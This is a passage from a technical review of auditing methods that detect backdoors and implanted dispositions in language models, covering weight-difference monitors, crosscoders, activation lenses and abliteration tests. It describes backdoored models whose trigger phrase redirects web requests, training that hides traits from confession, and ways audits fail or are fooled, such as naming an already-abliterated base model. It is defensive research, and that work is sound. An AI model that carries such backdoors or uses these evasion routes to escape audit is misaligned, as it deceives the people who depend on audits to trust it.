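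The explanation offered is that two of those words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations and had stretched the normal range. But when the experiment was repeated with rarer words, the rate rose only to 69.70%, so common words can't be the whole reason. (The retrained model was also somewhat incoherent, which makes the repeat harder to interpret.)

WeightWatch, which splits the change into directions, caught all the triggered prompts on one of the poisoned models. A simpler monitor that measured only the distance between the fine-tuned and base models' activations caught 11.5% of them. Preference training had also taught the poisoned model to refuse harmful requests, and a single distance can't separate this change from the backdoor.

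WeightWatch's main limitation for an auditor is that it can detect a trigger only if someone uses it in a conversation. It is therefore better suited to people who run a downloaded model for real users. They could keep the conversations it flags, and one of these might reveal a trigger that no auditor had guessed.

### Reading a backdoor from a one-page summary

An auditor would prefer to find a backdoor before anyone triggers it. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether a language model could do this from a summary of how a model's weights differ from those of its base model.

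The audited models were fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model from Google, trained to write code for web requests. In the backdoored ones, a secret phrase made the code send its request to a different address, ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". (Both endings are reserved for testing, so nobody can register such an address.)

A script turned each weight difference into one page of text, without running any text through either model. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its activation with that token's vector, and the script compared parts of the weight difference with the same vectors. One table listed the tokens most closely aligned with the main output directions. The other showed how the last feed-forward block had changed by listing, for each token in some example answers, the five tokens that the fine-tuning favoured most. A typical revealing row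 for a backdoored model showed that the fine-tuning had raised the score of "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", and that none of 22 clean fine-tunes had done so.

GPT-6 Astra then read the page, six example tasks and a brief stating what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). The probability that a flagged model is backdoored also depends on how rare backdoored models are.

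Bulut ran several controls to test what the verdicts depended on. When the script removed the rows that showed the redirect, Astra flagged none of the 47. When it removed the same number of other rows, Astra still flagged 41. When the brief said that the redirect was intended, Astra flagged one. These results are good evidence that Astra was using the relevant rows and comparing them with the brief.

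Another control was less informative. Some clean models had trained on just as many ".invalid" addresses, but only in answers to tasks that asked for them. Astra flagged 5 of 640 such models, but the word "invalid" appeared on only 2 of 736 pages for models of this type, so Astra could rarely have made the mistake the control was meant to detect.

Astra may not have been necessary. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47, though with 26 false positives compared with Astra's 7. Astra's average accuracy over several types of test was 92.8% and the script's was 88.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

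A test that did run the models found more backdoors, and it took only twelve passes through them. It gave each model the six example tasks with their reference answers, and recorded the tokens to which the fine-tuned model assigned at least twice the probability that the base model did. Astra then read a page listing those tokens.

| Models under review | Flagged from the weight summary | Flagged from the output comparison |
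|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

None of the example tasks contained the trigger phrase. Even so, the backdoor had evidently made the model slightly more likely to write "invalid". The increase was far too small to notice in ordinary answers, but it was visible in the model's output probabilities. An auditor with the weights can read those probabilities directly, so this is a sensible test to run first.

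The difference between 40 and 46 full fine-tunes could be chance (p = 0.07), but the difference on LoRA adapters could not. These adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the last feed-forward block was the same as in the base model and the more useful of the two tables was empty. A different summary might do better. Bulut cites other detectors that work on adapters, though several are classifiers that must be trained on labelled backdoored and clean adapters.

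All these counts concern one kind of backdoor in a 270-million-parameter model, and Bulut designed the page with that backdoor in mind. The page worked nearly as well for a redirect to another unfamiliar ending (14 of 16), but less well for code that sent an additional request (6 of 15), and not at all for a one-character change to the address (0 of 12). When another language model proposed two new harmful backdoors, Astra flagged 2 of 16 models. Detection also fell as poisoned examples became rarer, from 15 of 16 models when they made up 22% of the training data to 11 of 16 at 4%. In a small trial on a billion-parameter model, Astra flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones.

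### Training a model to describe its own changes

Summarizing a change in single words works for a backdoor that replaces one word with another, but a description in sentences would be more useful for other changes. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to write such descriptions.

The team started with a base model and made thousands of fine-tunes of it, each with a known change. They then trained a single LoRA adapter, A, to work with all of them. When someone adds A to fine-tune i and asks a fixed question q, the combined model should give the correct description yᵢ. Training minimises the average of

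−log P(yᵢ | q, base + ΔWᵢ + A)

over all the fine-tunes. If A has learned a general skill, it should also work on a fine-tune that it has never met.

In the main experiment, each fine-tuned model brought one topic, such as American basketball, into its answers whenever the user's message began with a secret code. The team trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on 100 others by asking each, "What topic were you trained on?" A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. On Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 with the adapter. Without it, the fine-tuned models scored 1.21 on the same question and 1.38 when asked 20 varied questions.

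The adapter didn't need the code, and it scored almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character absent from its training data. It could also describe LoRA fine-tunes larger than those it was trained on. On full fine-tunes, it still performed well for Gemma3-4B but less well for Qwen3-4B.

The adapter did not transfer to a different kind of change. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to summarise the news stories in a model's fine-tuning data, and it averaged 4.22. When they tested each adapter on the other's task, the scores fell to 1.25 and 1.22, about the same as with no adapter. An auditor would therefore need to know roughly what type of trait to expect and create thousands of examples of that type from the same base model.

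That could still be worthwhile for a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's auditors made almost no progress until they knew which politician the model favoured, and an adapter trained on fine-tunes loyal to thousands of different people might identify that politician. Goel and colleagues did not try this. Any such test would also need clean models, since an adapter that has only learned to name somebody would presumably name somebody for a clean model too.

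Finding the effect of a backdoor proved much easier than finding its trigger. When Goel and colleagues retrained the adapter to report the secret code, it failed on all 100 test fine-tunes for each of five models. They compare the problem to a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Reading the program shows that it can print "yes", but working out which input makes it do so may be impractical. Bulut's page doesn't show triggers either, but he cites a November 2026 method by Khilar that finds a token from the trigger phrase by examining the early matrices that process each token.

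### Looking for broad dispositions

WeightWatch's alarm is poorly suited to detecting a disposition that shows in ordinary conversations. If a model flatters everyone, the conversations used to set the normal range will already include flattery, so later examples won't fall outside that range.

The monitor looks more promising for a trait confined to one subject. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on models that other researchers had trained to forget certain topics, and set the range using conversations that didn't involve those topics. The monitor flagged 91% of completions about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget the books, but only 36% of completions about hazardous biology and hacking from a model trained to forget those subjects. An auditor could set the range with non-political conversations and then ask the model about politics. A flag would show that fine-tuning had changed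 how the model handles politics, but the auditor would still have to find out whether the change was a slant.

An auditor with no particular suspicion can look at the conversations that produce the highest and lowest values along each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, comparing each with its base model. They ran the same million conversations through all three. For each direction, GPT-5.1 read ten of the conversations at each extreme and summarised in at most ten words what they had in common. The table gives the share of directions whose summaries mentioned certain subjects.

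| Subject in the summary | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Mathematics or formulas | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| Emoji | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Prompts for Midjourney, an image generator | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Politics | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Some of these leads held up when the team questioned the models. On 50 requests where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in half its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Nobody seems to have documented this habit of Qwen's before. The trait is trivial, but the auditors found it without having to think of it in advance.

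The political result is the most relevant to implanted dispositions, but it is weaker than it first appears. Qwen's 0.5% consists of six directions. The summary of one describes "mostly Chinese political essays", which Zhong and Raghunathan take as a sign that Qwen's fine-tuning included Chinese ideological content. The summary of another is mainly about programming and mentions a single political incident.

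Llama's zero is also misleading. For one of its directions, two of the ten conversations were about official Chinese political theory, but the ten-word summary left them out because the other eight were about different things. When the team searched the most extreme conversations for the Chinese word for socialism, they found it in 15 of Qwen's, 11 of OLMo's and 10 of Llama's. An auditor should treat the six directions as a reason to question Qwen about politics, but the evidence that Qwen 2.5 follows the Chinese government's position on Taiwan comes from its answers.

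OLMo's training data is public, so the team could check whether a subject with no directions was also missing from the data. Politics was the subject of about 3.7% of the examples in one of OLMo's fine-tuning datasets but appeared in none of the summaries, while Midjourney appeared in about 0.1% of the examples and in three summaries. The number of directions is evidently a poor guide to how much training a subject received, and a subject with no directions may still have been in the data.

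The most direct attempt to read a broad disposition from weights failed. Bulut describes a November 2026 blog post by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, who gave a leading language model the weights of two fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, one sycophantic and one honest. In four attempts, it could not identify the sycophantic one from the weights alone, but it succeeded when it could also see attention patterns from running the models.

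Four attempts are very few, but they contrast with Bulut's earlier experiments on the same small model, in which a language model that could analyse the weights with its own code identified the backdoored model in all 17 pairs. Without a clean model for comparison, it flagged only 2 of 17. The redirect makes one unexpected word more likely at a predictable place, whereas flattery probably makes many ordinary words slightly more likely in many places, so no single row of a table would look strange.

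### Keeping only the largest piece

An auditor can simplify the weight difference and question the resulting model instead of reading the difference directly. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, introduces one such method, called rank truncation. For each matrix, the auditor keeps only the largest component of the difference, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and adds it to the base model.

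Truncation is meant to separate the trait from the training that hides it. Suppose training a trait produces the earlier difference, [[1.8, 0], [2.4, 0]], and later training against confession changes the total to [[1.8, −0.4], [2.4, 0.3]], which has singular values of 3 and 0.5. Keeping only the component with the larger singular value recovers the original difference exactly, so the model would have the trait without the training against confession. Real changes won't separate so neatly, but the post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports that truncation can isolate the implanted behaviour and discard the training that conceals it.

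The test models were the 56 from AuditBench, so the results are evidence about dispositions such as flattery and political loyalty. Truncation substantially outperformed earlier methods on models that had learned their trait from documents, but stayed close to the baseline on those that had learned it from example conversations. The document-trained models were also easier for Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator agent, so truncation helps most where auditors already had a good method.

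The same paper proposes adversarial decoding, which needs only the two models' output probabilities. As the model generates text, the method favours tokens to which the fine-tuned model assigns a higher probability than the reference model does. If fine-tuning has raised a revealing word's probability from 0.1% to 1%, ordinary sampling will still rarely produce it, but adversarial decoding will favour it because of the tenfold increase. The method matched rank truncation's performance, so an auditor may not need to decompose the weights.

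### Detecting removed refusals

People who download open-weight models often abliterate them to suppress refusals. This changes the model's behaviour broadly, with no secret trigger, and is easier to study than most dispositions because there are thousands of public examples. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) combines two measurements to detect abliteration.

One of them uses only the weights. It is the share of the squared singular values that belongs to the largest piece, averaged over matrices in the middle layers:

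E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

For the difference with singular values of 3 and 0.5, E₁ is 9/9.25, or about 0.97. Abliteration typically removes one direction from the weights, so it produces a high E₁.

For the other measurement, the auditor runs both models on harmful and harmless requests. In the base model, activations for the two types of request differ along a direction associated with refusing. The auditor measures the gap along that direction in the audited model and divides it by the gap in the base model. The ratio is close to 1 if the refusal mechanism is intact and closer to 0 the more of it has been removed.

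Hurtado evaluated both tests on 57 models without refusals and 37 harmless fine-tunes and merges. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen model without refusals scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.90 for the weights, 0.84 for the activations and 0.95 for the two combined. At the chosen threshold, the combined test caught 53 of the 57 and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37. On model families not used to set the threshold, it caught 90% of the models without refusals and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones.

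The weight measurement shows that someone made a concentrated edit, but it can't identify the trait by itself. When Hurtado trained an abliterated model to refuse again, E₁ was still 1.0. The edit could just as well be a LoRA adapter for legal writing. The activation measurement can connect the edit with refusals because researchers already know which direction to examine. An equivalent test for flattery would need a flattery direction.

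The method also depends on comparing the model with its original, unmodified base. If the uploader names a base that has already been abliterated, the weight difference shrinks, the activation ratio rises, and the model passes. This happened with both models Hurtado tried. An auditor should therefore get the base model from its original developer and check the hash or signature, whatever the uploader's model card says.

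### When there is no base model

When the base model is private, or the developer trained the audited model from scratch, a close relative may be an adequate substitute. Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the pretrained version instead of its true base, and E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, still high enough to detect the edit. The edit remained the dominant change even though the difference also included all the chat training. That training could easily obscure a subtler trait.

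An auditor can also decompose the audited model's weights directly, without subtracting the base model's. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on five backdoored models for which the weight difference had worked almost perfectly. At a false positive rate of about 10%, they caught every triggered completion from two of the models, 43% and 45% from two others, and 7% from the last, which is no better than guessing. The likely reason for the misses is that a weight matrix mostly reflects its random starting values and original training, so a small fine-tune may not appear among the largest components.

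Adversarial decoding doesn't require the base model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that it still works when the reference is a model given a prompt about safety. This suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed safety-related words without erasing them. Of these options, adversarial decoding is the most promising for finding dispositions because it was tested on models that had them.

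Language models can also examine a single model by themselves. Bulut cites a study by Zeng, Severi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could inspect a model's weights and run it. Astra flagged 73% and Opus 56% of 114 models in which someone had edited a few neurons to plant a backdoor. Of 103 unedited public models, Astra flagged only one and Opus two, but Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so an auditor would still have to decide whether to trust them.

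## Comparing outputs and internal activity with another model

An auditor can subtract one model's weights from another's only if the two have the same architecture. But any two chat models can answer the same prompts, so comparing outputs works even when the base model is private and the only available reference is a competitor's model. Comparing activations takes more work, but it can reveal a trait that happens not to appear in the answers.

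### Having a language model list the differences

An auditor who suspects no particular trait can give both models a varied set of ordinary prompts and ask a third model how their responses differ. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested such a procedure.

1. Collect one answer from each model to 1,000 real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.
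2. Have a language model (here Gemini 2.5 Flash) list the differences between each pair of answers.
3. Replace the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as the same kind of difference, and group similar differences automatically.
4. Summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers". Discard any group in which fewer than 65% of the differences point to the same model.
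5. Have a judge model check each hypothesis against the pairs of answers, without knowing which model the hypothesis points to. Then test the surviving hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

The last step is essential because a language model asked for differences will probably supply some, even when both sets of answers come from the same model.

Kempf and colleagues compared this procedure with one that uses a sparse autoencoder. In the second method, Llama 3.3 70B processes both models' answers, and the autoencoder breaks Llama's activations into features. The method then reports which features activate more often on one model's answers. It does not use the internal activations of the two models being compared, so both methods can detect only what appears in the answers.

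The team scored each hypothesis on the new prompts. Suppose the judge finds that a hypothesis applies to m of n prompts, and that it points to the right model in c of those m. Then

frequency = m / n and accuracy = c / m

Earlier work had combined frequency and accuracy into one number, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears every time but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. An auditor looking for a narrow implanted trait would be much more interested in the rare but reliable behaviour. The team also measured how many hypotheses survived the initial check, and had three language models rate how interesting and how abstract each one was.

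The paper calls the two methods comparable because their hypotheses had similar average accuracy, frequency and interestingness, but on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, average accuracy was 72.3% for the autoencoder method and 63.4% for the simpler one. The simpler method produced the description that the newer version used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method produced the description that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw those tables. An auditor looking for a disposition would generally find the simpler method's description easier to use.

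None of these scores measures how many real differences a method misses, so two methods can score similarly and both miss the trait that matters. This happened with a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. Both methods detected that the altered model gave shorter and sometimes repetitive answers, which were side effects of the training, but neither detected the assumption.

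Kempf and colleagues found that the model did show the trait on questions such as what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts gave it a good opportunity to do so. Even on those, fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user. A further test on 513 more suitable prompts found no significant difference between the models. An auditor should therefore add prompts on subjects where a hidden trait would do harm, such as politics, medicine and money, instead of relying on a general collection.

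Both methods succeeded on a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained to give risky financial advice. The simpler method produced the hypothesis that the model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This hypothesis applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model every time. The same method also revealed that the altered model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original.

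When an auditor tests dozens of hypotheses about how two models differ, a few will pass by chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that corrects for this. It groups prompts by subject, generates one hypothesis for each group and tests whether the hypothesis helps tell the two models' answers apart. It then controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported differences that aren't real. At a rate of 5%, a list of 20 differences should contain, on average, at most about one that is false.

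Kempf and colleagues also compared token probabilities instead of finished answers. They ran one model's answers through both models and selected the tokens where the predictions differed most, relative to how uncertain each model was. On the two Gemini versions, this mostly found formatting habits, such as whether an equation begins with one dollar sign or two. Bulut's twelve-pass comparison had better results with token probabilities, but the difference in that case was a single unexpected word.

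### The Activation Difference Lens

A trait may leave traces in a model's activations even on prompts where the answers look normal. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a method they call the Activation Difference Lens to find such traces on text unrelated to the fine-tuning.

1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 random web texts. Record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text.
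2. At each of the five positions, subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average over the texts. For position j, this gives δⱼ = mean of (h_fine-tuned,ⱼ − h_base,ⱼ). Averaging cancels most of what is peculiar to individual texts and leaves the shift they have in common.
3. Translate the shift into words. One technique, the logit lens, treats δⱼ as if it were the model's final activation and lists the tokens it would favour. Another, Patchscope, inserts a multiple of δⱼ into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated tokens, and records which token the model writes next.
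4. Steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δⱼ to its activations at every token while it answers 20 ordinary requests. A grader model helps to find the largest multiple that still produces coherent text.

For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the translated tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the team steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the output recommended high-growth stocks instead, although neither the web texts nor the request had mentioned money.

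The team tested the method on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from invented documents. Six had learned to give bad advice, six played a guessing game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

An investigator agent running on GPT-5 received the translated tokens and the steered answers. It could also send a few prompts to both models before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5. For comparison, other agents received only the models' ordinary answers but could send more prompts.

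| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The 91% is less impressive than it looks, because a grade of 2 on a false-fact model requires only the general topic, such as cake baking. Higher grades require specific false claims, such as baking at 450 degrees. Knowing the topic is still valuable, since Sheshadri and colleagues' agent often needed only a subject to ask about. Like that agent's success rates, these figures don't measure false alarms, because all 33 models had a planted objective.

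The lens also works with an imperfect reference model. For five false facts in each of two model families, the team compared the altered chat model with the pretrained model rather than with the chat model it was made from. The difference then included the effects of all the ordinary chat training, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. An auditor who can find only the pretrained version of a model could still try this method.

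### When the traces fade

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can predict them slightly better by always representing baking, even when the text is about something else.

They tested this by removing the shift while the fine-tuned model ran. Along the direction δ, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation with the base model's and left everything else alone:

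h_new = P h_base + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting unrelated text, as would be expected if the shift had been interfering with those predictions. The result on unrelated text was unclear for the third, a Gemma model, because replacing activations along almost any direction impaired the model somewhat.

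If this explanation is right, more varied training data should leave weaker traces. When the team mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data, even a small share weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of web text and fine-tuning data, the agents no longer averaged above 2. Some of the models also learned the false facts less well, so weaker training explains part of the decline. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a pretrained model into a chat model left little or no detectable trace.

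The lens therefore works best on a model whose last stage of training was short and narrow, as a hobbyist's fine-tune may be. Finding nothing in a more broadly trained model is very weak evidence that it has no implanted disposition. For the same reason, Minder and colleagues warn that narrow model organisms may be unrealistic stand-ins for ordinary fine-tunes. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise found that how well interpretability methods work on a model organism depends strongly on its training.

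Newer methods try to get more information from the same small shifts. The logit lens assumes that a direction at the middle layer already means what it would mean at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) relaxes this assumption by first estimating how the shift δ changes the final activation. Let J be the matrix of how much each number in the final activation changes with each number at the middle layer. The final activation then moves by about Jδ, and the method translates Jδ into tokens rather than δ.

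*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) aims to describe activation differences in sentences. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words and then reconstructs the activation from those words. It is trained on single activations from the original model, so using it on the difference between two models' activations assumes that subtracting activations also subtracts their meanings.

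*Diff Mining* (2026) records how fine-tuning changed the scores of possible next tokens across a collection of texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, then condenses the changes into a short list of characteristic tokens. It doesn't use activations. When a model had been fine-tuned on two subjects, one version of the method separated the tokens for each. This could help when auditing a published model, whose developer may have had several aims. But all these methods rely on signs of the fine-tuning in such unrelated text, so varied training data would probably weaken them too.

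### Crosscoders

Subtracting activations makes sense only if their entries correspond across the two models. They don't correspond in Llama and Qwen, because each model developed its own internal directions from a different random start. Some pairs of models also have activations of different lengths. A crosscoder can be used instead. It is a network that learns a set of features common to both models, with a separate vector for each feature in each model.

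When feature j is active with strength fⱼ, it adds fⱼdⱼᴬ to the reconstruction of model A's activation and fⱼdⱼᴮ to the reconstruction of model B's. Training adjusts the features and vectors so that a small number of active features can reconstruct both activations well. If only model A uses a feature, its vector for model B should be close to zero. The usual measure is the relative norm:

Rⱼ = ‖dⱼᴬ‖ / (‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖)

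A feature with vectors of length 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B has a relative norm of 0.9 and looks nearly exclusive to A. A feature with vectors of equal length in both has a relative norm of 0.5.

This measure can lead an auditor to report that fine-tuning added concepts that the base model already had. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original way of training a crosscoder penalises the lengths of the vectors, which can shrink a feature's vector for one model to zero even though that model still uses the feature. It can also split one shared feature into two that each seem to belong to a single model. Most of the 3,176 features that seemed to be only in the chat model were not specific to it.

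Changing the training largely fixed the problem. The revised crosscoder keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising length. The features it found only in the chat model were easier to interpret. One responded when a user stated something false, and others responded to particular kinds of request that the model refuses.

When the two models share an architecture, a simpler option is to train a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between their activations, as Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) did in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. To measure how much of the behavioural change the autoencoder captured, they added its reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. This closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions,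 compared with 60% for a crosscoder. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that such an autoencoder needs activations of the same size from both models, and describes crosscoders as a way to compare models whose activation sizes differ.

### A dictionary in three parts

An ordinary crosscoder is biased towards shared features because each one helps reconstruct both models' activations. To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, introduced the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves some features for each model. In the main version, 5% of the 131,072 features can be used only by model A, 5% only by model B, and the other 90% by both.

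Call these sets I_A, I_B and I_S. Training minimises

‖x_A − x̂_A(I_A ∪ I_S)‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B(I_B ∪ I_S)‖² + αL_aux

summed over the training data. Here x_A is model A's activation, and x̂_A(I_A ∪ I_S) is its reconstruction from A's own features and the shared ones. The last term revives features that have stopped activating. Since A's own features play no part in reconstructing model B, nothing pushes them to become shared.

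The activations being compared also have to correspond to the same piece of text in both models. One model may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9", so Jiralerspong and Bricken match the text and use the activation at the last token of each matching piece. Collecting 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chat, took about a day on three high-end processors, and training took another day on one. Describing the features required about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 for each pair of models, which may be the larger expense for an outside auditor.

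To check that the shared features connect the two models, the team took a vector that makes Llama flatter its users and used those features to translate it into Qwen's activations. Adding the translated vector to Qwen made it flatter users in much the same way.

Another test used artificial data containing 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. The dedicated design recovered more of these exclusive concepts than two other crosscoders, but it usually produced more false positives, labelling features exclusive when they were shared or matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because an auditor can test and discard them, but can't test a feature that the method missed. This is reasonable for a first search, as long as nobody treats the features it flags as findings.

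### National narratives in Llama and Qwen

Comparing two models can produce thousands of features to sort through. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, each model had 6,553 exclusive features. The descriptions of 5,129 of Qwen's features and 4,133 of Llama's passed an accuracy check. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as possibly concerning.

Most of the flagged features were about violence, sex, hacking and similar subjects. Many had a near-duplicate among the other model's supposedly exclusive features. A feature could also score perfectly on a separate test of exclusivity without being important. In a random sample of features with that score, one of Llama's was about hiking trails and one of Qwen's was about leap years.

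The team called one of the remaining features, found in Qwen, "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. When asked about the significance of 4 June 1989, Qwen normally declined to answer. Suppressing the feature made it describe the protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian casualties, while amplifying the feature made it say that the government's actions had been aimed at social stability and national unity. Narrower features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Amplifying the Hong Kong feature made Qwen reply to "What's on your mind?" with official slogans.

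Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. When asked which nation was the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama normally suggested Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. With the feature amplified, it named the United States as a leader in economics, military power, innovation, human rights and several other fields.

The team steered with each of the two main features on 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. Each feature strongly changed the answers of the model it came from and had almost no effect on the other model. The team also asked the steered models about other countries, to check whether the features represented propaganda or national pride in general. Qwen began talking about the Communist Party, and Llama about America.

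A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found a CCP alignment feature in the DeepSeek model that worked much like Qwen's. Anthropic presents this as confirmation that the method finds similar behaviours consistently. That confirmation is weakened because DeepSeek built its model on the pretrained version of Qwen3-8B, so the feature may have come from Alibaba's original training rather than arising separately in each model.

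The GPT-OSS result is better evidence that the method can find traits nobody has named, because earlier research had led the team to expect political features in the Chinese models but not the feature they found in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing this feature made GPT-OSS attempt song lyrics it would normally refuse, although it mostly got them wrong. Amplifying it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to share a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe.

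### How often the features recur

Crosscoder training is partly random, so the features change from run to run. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the dedicated version five times on Llama and Qwen. Three runs reserved 5% of the features for each model and differed only in their random starting point, while the other two reserved 3% and 1% respectively.

| Feature | Model | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
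| CCP alignment | Qwen | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese lending abroad | Qwen | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong's status | Qwen | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan's status | Qwen | 2 of 5 |
| Falun Gong | Qwen | 1 of 5 |

The American exceptionalism feature was missing from one of the three crosscoder runs with identical settings, so an auditor who trained only one crosscoder could have concluded that only Qwen had a national narrative. Deciding whether two runs found the same feature also takes some judgement. In one run, the closest match to CCP alignment seems to have been a feature described as covering authoritarian governments in general, with a focus on communist ones.

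An ordinary crosscoder, trained once for comparison, also found a broad feature of this kind in Qwen. But 1,897 other features ranked above it as more exclusive to Qwen, so an auditor who read only the first thousand would have missed it. The ordinary crosscoder did not find a feature for American exceptionalism.

### A difference between models is not a measure of slant

The crosscoder treats Llama and Qwen symmetrically, with neither as a neutral standard. Swapping them in the loss only swaps the labels on the two exclusive sets. Both models' lists contain a national narrative, so an auditor who suspected Qwen and read only its list might find the CCP alignment feature and wrongly conclude that Llama was unbiased.

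The choice of reference model also determines which traits the comparison can reveal. If both models flatter their users in the same way, the crosscoder should put flattery among the shared features, and an auditor who reads only the exclusive features won't see it. Comparing Qwen with another Chinese model could hide the CCP alignment feature for the same reason. Comparing the suspect model with several others, from developers with different interests, reduces this risk.

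Even a truly exclusive feature doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that Llama may still have the concept of alignment with the party. They claim only that Qwen has a distinct direction for it with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. For example, the crosscoder duplicated the safety features, assigning each model its own, even though both models refused similar requests.

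Steering gives some information about how a feature affects ordinary answers, and the results differ for the two national features. Suppressing CCP alignment made Qwen discuss subjects it normally avoids, so the feature evidently contributes to Qwen's usual behaviour. Suppressing American exceptionalism had no notable effect on Llama. Amplifying it shows that Llama can produce nationalistic answers, but that is weak evidence that its usual answers lean that way. Measuring how far they lean requires matched questions and outside evidence of the kind that Lim, Röttger and other researchers have used.

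The right controls can sometimes narrow down where a difference between models came from. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a reference model to match the suspect's activations on one set of prompts, then looking for other prompts where the two still diverge. In a test of censorship, the divergence rose sharply on prompts about subjects sensitive in China. The pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2 showed no such rise, so chat training in general doesn't produce it. The paper concludes that the divergence is specific to the suspect model's later training, but that this doesn't show anyone installed it deliberately.

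## Testing for a trait with probes and partial fine-tuning

Comparing two models may lead an auditor to suspect a specific trait, such as flattery or a bias towards one government. Matched questions can test for the trait, but only if some of them create the conditions in which it appears. An auditor with the weights can also check whether the model's activations have moved in a direction associated with the trait, or train a copy of the model on examples of the trait and see how readily it learns. Both methods need examples of the suspected trait, so they are of little use to an auditor who doesn't yet know what to suspect.

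### Trait vectors

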